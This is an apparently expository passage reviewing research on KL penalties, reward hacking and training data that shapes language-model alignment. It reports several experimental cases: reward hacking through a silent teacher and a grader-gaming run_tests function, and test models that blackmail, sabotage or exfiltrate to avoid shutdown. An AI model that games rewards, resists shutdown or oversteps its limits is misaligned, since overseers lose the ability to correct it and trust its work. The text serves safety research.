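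The problem starts with the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Imitation learning makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the later penalty keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent ‖ person). Suppose a person never throws the dishes away, while the imitator does so with probability 1%. The imitator looks excellent, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. If an agent throws the dishes away half the time, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is 1.6 nats, but KL(agent ‖ person) is infinite.

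A careful imitator has good reason to leave that 1%. A Bayesian imitator considers many hypotheses about how the person acts and averages their predictions, giving more weight to hypotheses that are plausible and fit the demonstrations. Hypotheses that are wrong about familiar situations have already made bad predictions and lost their weight. In a new situation, hypotheses that made the same predictions about every recorded action may make different ones, and the imitator has no evidence to choose between them.

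Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its program. Suppose a robot learns from a person's cleaning demonstrations in a house that has never had a power cut. One hypothesis predicts that the person will always clean normally. Another predicts that the person will clean normally until the first power cut, and then do whatever earns the robot the most reward. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations without a power cut never change their relative weights. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first one's. After a power cut, the robot can follow the second hypothesis for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats.

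Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any event that has not happened before. The KL budget an agent needs to earn nearly the maximum reward depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the reward and the event. It does not depend on how carefully the demonstrators behaved or how long the agent acts afterwards. Collecting more demonstrations leaves fewer simple events that are still new, but this raises the necessary budget extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

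#### A teacher that says nothing

To test part of the argument, they trained a policy from Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate network scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The policy received these scores as rewards until the conversation reached 256 tokens (short pieces of text). They limited the policy's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

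With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the scoring network rated as neutral, at 0.5 each. Silent turns use few tokens, so many fit in the conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript was full of silence, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

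A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores what a student says. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. The training also made the teacher worse. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the original model over the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat policy 88.7%.

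When Cohen and colleagues made conversations longer without raising the total divergence budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A limit that looks strict for each token can therefore allow a large total divergence over a long conversation, so they recommend that developers track the total.

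The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour that an imitator failed to rule out, while staying close to that imitator. It does not show that the behaviour with the highest reward is usually simple, which the theorem also requires. Silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded, and it happened to earn a high reward here. Mixtral also only roughly approximates a Bayesian imitator.

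### A base policy that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three equally plausible hypotheses remain after the power cut:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the counter | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
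| Move the chairs | 30% | 40% | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| Throw the dishes away | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the averages, so an agent can exploit the 3% chance of throwing the dishes away. An imitator that uses the lowest probabilities rules that action out. Those probabilities add up to only 70%, so the imitator asks a person what to do the remaining 30% of the time.

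The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it. If one of those hypotheses is correct, this probability is at most the person's real probability of taking the action, so an agent within 2 nats of the imitator is also within 2 nats of the person. This resembles pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, but it lowers an action's probability instead of its estimated value.

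Earlier work by Cohen and others showed that the agent's requests for help become rare over time, but until then someone must be available to answer them. An agent that stays this close to people may also miss solutions that no person would think of. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a modern language model. A team could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action, but the models might all miss the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a failure could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

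### Rare responses with enormous scores

Even with a trustworthy base policy, a KL penalty can fail because of certain kinds of error in the reward. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the base policy. The error is light-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e⁻ᵗ, and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t² does.

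With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can behave like the base policy nearly all the time and occasionally give a response with an enormous error. To raise its average score by at least 10, it needs a response with an error of at least t in a fraction 10/t of cases. The KL cost of doing this is:

| Error, t | How often it is needed | Cost if the tail is 1/t² | Cost if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
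| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in proxy reward with less KL divergence from the base policy by seeking larger errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

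If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of true value. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects how useful an answer is.

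The paper looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, mainly by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. It also searched for texts that one of the reward models would overrate. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from its base policy, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore gave little opportunity for catastrophic Goodhart, although later ones might. The theorem also proves only that the bad policies exist, and training may not find them.

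Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure, because a test that gives either 0 or 1 can't produce an enormous score. An agent can still score 1 without doing the task as intended, so ordinary reward hacking remains possible.

### Penalising the states an agent reaches

If the KL divergence rises too little when rare behaviour becomes common, a designer can choose a different penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives one from a definition of a reasonable proxy. Under this definition, the proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy whose true reward is lower than the base policy's.

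One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained on the proxy blocked a slip road, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation measured on their driving did not predict the failure.

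The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which starts from the same ratios as KL but doesn't take their logarithm:

χ² = average of (new policy's share / base policy's share) − 1

The average is over the states and actions that the new policy visits. Suppose the cleaning robot's base policy spends 10% of its steps wiping and 90% on other things, and the new policy spends 40% and 60%. Then χ² = 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.67 − 1, or about 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

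true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of its rewards. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. A proxy with a weaker correlation needs a stronger penalty.

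To see how much stricter this is than KL, set each limit just loose enough to permit a quantilizer with q = 0.1:

| Limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million outcome |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | About 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | About 0.3% |
| No action more than 10 times as likely | 0.001% |

The second change is to compare the states that the policies reach, as well as their actions. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the base policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at every step, but these differences accumulated, like the copying errors described earlier, until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this drift but is harder to calculate, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a separate network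 to distinguish the two policies' states and actions.

They compared penalties in five environments. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, and higher numbers are better in every row. (The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.)

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
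| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. The KL penalty prevented this in almost every case, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators the policy performed only about as well as its base policy. The chi-squared penalty achieved most of the possible improvement for glucose and traffic, but only about a tenth of it for the pandemic. The chatbot gives one response per prompt, so comparing states adds nothing to comparing actions, and the small advantage of chi-squared there is within the variation between runs. The choice between comparing states and comparing actions should matter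 more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the chi-squared penalty on visited states worked over a wider range.

Their result answers part of Cohen and colleagues' objection. The imitator's rare mistakes matter less if the penalty discourages the agent from amplifying them, and the imitator doesn't have to match a person exactly, because the bound compares the agent with the imitator. But the correlation r has to hold on average over everything the base policy does, including what it does in new situations. A designer who estimates r from familiar situations can't be sure the estimate still holds in a new one, such as the first power cut.

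### Correcting the reward or the training

A large distance from the base policy isn't always a sign of reward hacking. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty on this distance and made the reward model more conservative instead. They repeatedly generated sets of 64 responses and picked the highest-scoring one from each. They then trained the reward model to score these lower relative to ordinary responses while still predicting people's recorded preferences, so a response kept a high score only if the preference data supported it.

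They tested this on a model with a billion parameters that summarised online posts. A larger language model judged how often its summaries were better than ones written by people:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | KL divergence | Without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, performance collapsed with the ordinary reward model. The pessimistic reward model did slightly better without the penalty than with it, and the resulting policy was more than 100 nats from the base policy. The best scores for the two reward models were almost the same, so on this task the pessimistic model replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the ordinary method 91.8%.

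Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the reward model and changed how the policy searches for high scores. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy makes the score drop. For example, one arrangement of brackets might fool a grader when similar answers do not. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes during training, which favours broad peaks. It doesn't require the policy to stay near its starting point.

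In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to solve school mathematics problems, with another small language model as the judge. It began with 37.5% of its answers correct. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9%, while a KL penalty raised it to 55.5% and gradient regularisation to 67.8%. When a program checked the final answers instead, the results differed much less, at 72.9% with no penalty, 72.4% with KL and 75.7% with gradient regularisation. This may help explain why some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rules that a program can check, as Ackermann and colleagues report.

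Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and the largest model they trained had 3 billion parameters. They also warn that the method could favour a hack on a broad peak, where many similar responses earn undeservedly high scores, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### When the penalty also prevents learning

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the base policy, including useful ones. If the base policy rarely writes correct solutions to difficult problems, learning to write them increases the penalty, just as learning a hack does. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a coding experiment.

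Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any answer in which the model had written a function called run_tests that ran without an error, so the model could earn full reward with a function that tested nothing. During training, the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation, described the model as a programmer. The researchers then tested the model under four system prompts, including one that prohibited hacking, and checked its solutions against proper tests.

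| Training | Accuracy, average of four prompts | Hacking rate, range over four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in 53.6% of its responses even when the prompt told it not to. The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the hacking, but also most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful changes to the policy.

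The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' own method. The model trains on the programming problems under the programmer prompt without a KL penalty. Separately, it responds to prompts that have no system message, and the penalty applies only to those responses. Zhao and colleagues argue that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless prompted otherwise, and that this persona influences its behaviour under other prompts too. Preserving it should stop a habit learned under one prompt from spreading to others.

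That explanation alone doesn't account for why hacking also disappeared under the programmer prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the preserved persona made the model less likely to try the hack during training, so the model was rarely rewarded for it. They did not test this separately. If they are right, the method depends on the hack being rare at first, and it might fail with a model that already hacks under its default prompt.

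The evidence on hacking is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Under the programmer prompt, accuracy was 45.4% without a penalty and 40.7% with the ordinary one, but the runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Under the default prompt, training without a penalty didn't improve accuracy. The experiment used only one model and one known flaw in a grader, and it counted a response as hacking only if it exploited that flaw and gave a wrong solution.

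## Which examples change how a language model behaves in new situations?

A KL penalty preserves a base policy's faults along with its strengths. If the base policy would sometimes blackmail a person, a model that stays close to it may do the same. Developers can add examples of better behaviour, but they can't write one for every situation the model will encounter, so they need examples that also change its behaviour in situations unlike the ones shown.

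Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem with Claude 4 in 2025. In one of its fictional tests, a model with access to company email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and which training data changed the behaviour.

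### A gap in the safety data

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Claude's safety training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour. Training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety data might not have covered this kind of situation, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, its initial training on huge amounts of text.

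Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat, in which the model never used tools such as email. That data had been enough for chatbots, but not for agents that act by themselves. Pre-training text also includes many science-fiction stories about dangerous AIs. They suggest that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

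In a test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to associate good behaviour with a character called Claude, and it was less likely to play that character under another name. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem. In later experiments, misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the rewards having caused it.

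### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic began by training on situations much like the tests. It used Claude to generate tens of thousands of honeypots, which are scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, the AI could sabotage a competing system to avoid being shut down. A language model then filtered the transcripts and kept about 10,000 in which the AI did not use the unethical option. Supervised fine-tuning on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misaligned actions (actions against its developers' intentions) from 22% to 15%. These figures are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

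This is a weak result for behaviour cloning, since the demonstrations closely resembled the tests and all showed the right action. The team then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how the AI explained itself, by adding instructions to the system prompt while generating responses. The most effective instruction told the AI to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. The team deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to respond this way without it. The rate of misaligned actions fell to about 3%.

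The AI refused in both datasets, but its explanations differed. In one transcript generated without the instruction, the AI mostly weighs its assigned goals before ruling out sabotage. In another, generated with the instruction, it explains that changing performance data would be falsification and plans to object to an unfair comparison through proper channels. These explanations appeared in the visible response because the team had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.

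A refusal with little explanation fits many rules. The AI may have refused because sabotage is wrong, because it was busy with another task, or because the plan seemed unlikely to work. The cleaning demonstrations that never included a power cut were ambiguous in the same way. Explaining the refusal makes some of those rules less plausible.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The most efficient dataset consisted of transcripts in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. It contained no honeypots. One user, who is responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity, wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The AI declines to pick a threshold by itself. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing fast automatic action only where the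 effects are small and easy to reverse.

Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypots with improved responses:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
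| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice in six steps, with Claude doing most of the writing:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem where the stakes are moderately high.
3. Draft a prompt for each scenario.
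4. Review the prompt and rewrite it, for example by removing background that a real user would not provide.
5. Generate a response, with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to match that section as closely as possible.

When the team skipped the fourth step, the rate of misaligned actions was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the sixth, it was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Good scenarios therefore achieved little without carefully revised responses. The pipeline also depends on a model that can recognise a better answer when given the constitution. The team had tried filtering the honeypot transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than the first filter, probably because the preference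 model had no clear standard for good behaviour in such situations.

### Why training near the test can hide a problem

Suppose an AI misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas of every kind, and its developer has a test for only one kind. Training on that kind might reduce misbehaviour there to 1% but leave it at 20% in all the others. The developer would then have lost the only warning of a much larger problem. If the training data instead resembles none of the dilemmas, the tested kind is as unfamiliar to the model as the rest, so a fall to 1% on the test is some evidence that misbehaviour has fallen in all of them.

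Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this problem. Training on honeypots reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests, but not in separate automated audits. The small advice dataset produced the best overall score on an older version of those audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, but not Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

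Training directly on a test can still make sense for a narrow fault, such as a particular prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Blackmail was different because Anthropic saw it as a symptom of a broader failure.

Tests kept separate from training also cover only some situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that it might still act harmfully in situations they did not test. In July 2026, Anthropic published four new case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers.

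### Are the reasons doing the work?

Kutasov and colleagues warn that laboratories with other models and training methods may get different results. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the effect of reasons on small open models, where they could vary the data with fewer resources.

In their simplest experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on worked mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers, as if boxing applied only to mathematics. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate on other questions rose to 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% even when training ignored the boxed answers themselves, so the model did not need direct practice at producing them.

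De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced the stated rule with an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set. The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers to other questions. The irrelevant sentence thus produced about 60% of the improvement that stating the rule did, and they cannot explain why. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, with rates as low as 21.5%. The rule's content clearly helps, but a comparison that doesn't include an irrelevant sentence can exaggerate how much. Kutasov and colleagues compared several instructions about values and goals with no instruction, but not with an irrelevant one, so part of the drop from 15% to 3% could come from other changes in the responses.

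De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a similar model to show concern for animals, and separately to argue against its own shutdown. In both cases, training responses that gave explicit reasons for the trait had a stronger effect than ones that made similar recommendations on practical grounds. The animal-welfare result is partly due to how the effect was measured, because a judge scored how much concern for animals the model expressed, and the practical responses expressed much less of it. The shutdown result shows that reasons can strengthen bad behaviour as well as good. A model trained on responses with explicit reasons kept recommending itself to a university help desk during a system change, even after the user had repeatedly asked only for a short note.

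### Teaching a character through documents

If a model falls back on expectations from pre-training, developers can also try to change those expectations. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated documents that resemble pre-training text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution, then trained the model on a small set of general chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation.

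To keep the documents varied, Claude listed about a hundred document types, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of the model revised each draft against the constitution, and a final step scored the results and removed poor ones. The instructions called for some neutral or critical documents and prohibited invented facts about the outside world, which the model might learn as true.

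The team also generated stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. The narration showed why the AI acted as it did, and how it handled self-criticism or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In the best reported result, a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is not comparable with the earlier 22%, because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with little safety training.

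Adding more documents kept helping up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter. The stories emphasised psychological health, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the AI answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented fewer details than models trained on the conversations. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, while the conversations might teach the AI to make up answers about itself. The documents' advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. Even after training on documents, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think",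 so they had not fully adopted the character.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a larger advantage for documents. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about animal welfare and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a new 26-question test of reasoning about animals, the document-trained model scored 77% and the question-and-answer model scored 40%. However, the document-trained model learned from 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, about 27 times the other model's 0.19 million, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the format.

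Documents that described AI assistants as compassionate towards animals had more effect than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI, which suggests that describing the assistant's character matters. Models trained on animal-welfare documents also showed more compassion towards people, whom the documents never mentioned.

### Changing the pre-training text

Developers can make similar changes earlier by removing or adding text about AI in pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on models with 6.9 billion parameters. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about hostile non-human characters. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the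 other.

The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Some questions had matching documents in the training data, and others did not:

| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
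| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often describe an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right response. The filtered training data contained little or nothing about such decisions. Recovery data helps robots for a similar reason. Filtering may still be the better tool for removing dangerous knowledge, and Anthropic has experimented with filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

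The effect remained after Tice and colleagues trained all the models on the same conversations and preference data. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model 34%. Developers needn't restart pre-training to get most of this benefit. Without that system prompt, the rate was 13.2% when the positive documents appeared throughout pre-training and 15.2% when they appeared only in an extra stage at the end. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

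These tests measure which action a small model selects from a list, not what it does when it has tools. Tice and colleagues trained only one model in each condition and did not use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics or coding.

### What later training preserves

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether habits learned from documents survive the rest of training. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one with no SDF and three that combined constitution documents with different kinds of chat data. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Throughout this training, the models with constitution documents kept their advantage over the one without, and combining the documents with reinforcement learning worked better than using either alone.

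OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues' experiment. One version was trained on documents showing AIs behaving well, another on documents showing them behaving badly, and a third on no such documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

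On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On tests based on conversations, the two versions with documents usually scored similarly, at or above the version with no documents. On one of these tests, the version with documents about badly behaved AIs scored higher than the other version with documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document might make the topic of AI alignment more prominent for the model.

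The two laboratories' results don't directly conflict. Anthropic's documents explained one character and its principles in detail, while OpenAI's described many separate choices by fictional AIs. The later training also differed, with Anthropic's rewarding harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarding correct solutions. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted in one case and faded in the other, but neither experiment separates the two.

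Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that a value weakened under ordinary supervised training. After 2,500 unrelated conversations, their document-trained model scored 47.9% and the comparison model scored 41.7%. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. The comparison model's score had risen from 40% without any more data about animals, so the test probably also measures general skill at answering questions.

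Model Spec Midtraining, which Anthropic published in May 2026, aims to make later safety training more effective. Before the model sees any demonstrations, it trains on documents about its specification, a written account of how it should behave. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two public versions of Qwen3-32B. Both models had learned from Claude's responses to accept impermanence, including their own, but only one had first trained on documents about this philosophy. The researchers then trained both further on unrelated examples and measured how often each chose murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system) in fictional tests.

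At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the version with documents had lost 39%. If the original model misbehaved 45% of the time and training had cut this to 5%, these losses would raise the rate to about 40% without documents and 21% with them. Each result comes from a single run. Before the additional training, the documents reduced exfiltration from 20% to 0% but raised murder from 4.7% to 8.7%.

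### Learning from another model's responses

This kind of training can also make a model less capable, which is easy to miss if a team tests only for safety. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on Claude's responses about impermanence, its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from about 70% to 48%. The score fell partly because the model often failed to give a final answer, but it also did worse on the questions it completed.

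The loss depended partly on which model wrote the training responses. In smaller experiments, de la Fuente and Conmy asked different models to rewrite the same responses about animal welfare or self-preservation, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the results. Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA score fell from about 73% to between 67% and 69% after training on its own rewrites, and to between 57% and 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Rewrites by a larger Qwen model lowered the score about as little as its own. A writing style close to that of the model being trained therefore seems to matter more than the ability of the model that wrote the responses. The same pattern did not appear on a test of general knowledge or on mathematics problems, so the loss may not affect every skill.

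GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended traits more strongly than the learner's own rewrites did. To keep that advantage, de la Fuente and Conmy returned to Qwen3-32B and mixed about 10,000 of Claude's responses with about 3,000 of Qwen's own responses to general requests. This method is called replay because it repeats behaviour the model already has.

| Training for Qwen3-32B | GPQA score | Misaligned actions |
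|---|---|---|
| None | About 70% | 40% to 46% |
| Claude's responses | 48% | 2% to 3% |
| Qwen's own responses about impermanence | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's responses, mixed with replay | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's responses, then replay | 71% | 41% |

Replay preserved both the new behaviour and the GPQA score only when the team mixed it in from the start. When the team added it afterwards, the model recovered its ability but lost almost all of the intended change. Sonnet's answers to the same general requests did not restore the GPQA score, which suggests that the model needs examples of its own writing. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in its advice experiment because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own training data.

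### Adding tools that nobody needed

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the situations used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's existing safety tasks mostly consisted of a harmful request from a user, with a short system prompt or none. The team added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but did not change the user's messages. The tools were never useful for the request, and a person was always present in the conversation.

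With these additions, performance on the honeypot tests improved faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction but small, though significant, in their detailed results. They attribute it to greater variety in the training tasks. One plausible reason is that the model had previously practised safe behaviour only in conversations without tools, so it treated situations with tools as different.

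Training on a broader range of tasks may also help when the reward targets good character. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people or programs tried to undermine them.

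None of this makes a faulty reward safe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it, and they say developers still need rewards that agree with the constitution. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, for instance because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to hack.

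### Predicting side effects before training

Teaching a model one value can also change its other values, and the descriptions of two values are a poor guide to whether teaching one will change the other. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these effects for values from Claude's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four open models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on 66 values, using scenarios where two values conflict and the model has to favour one.

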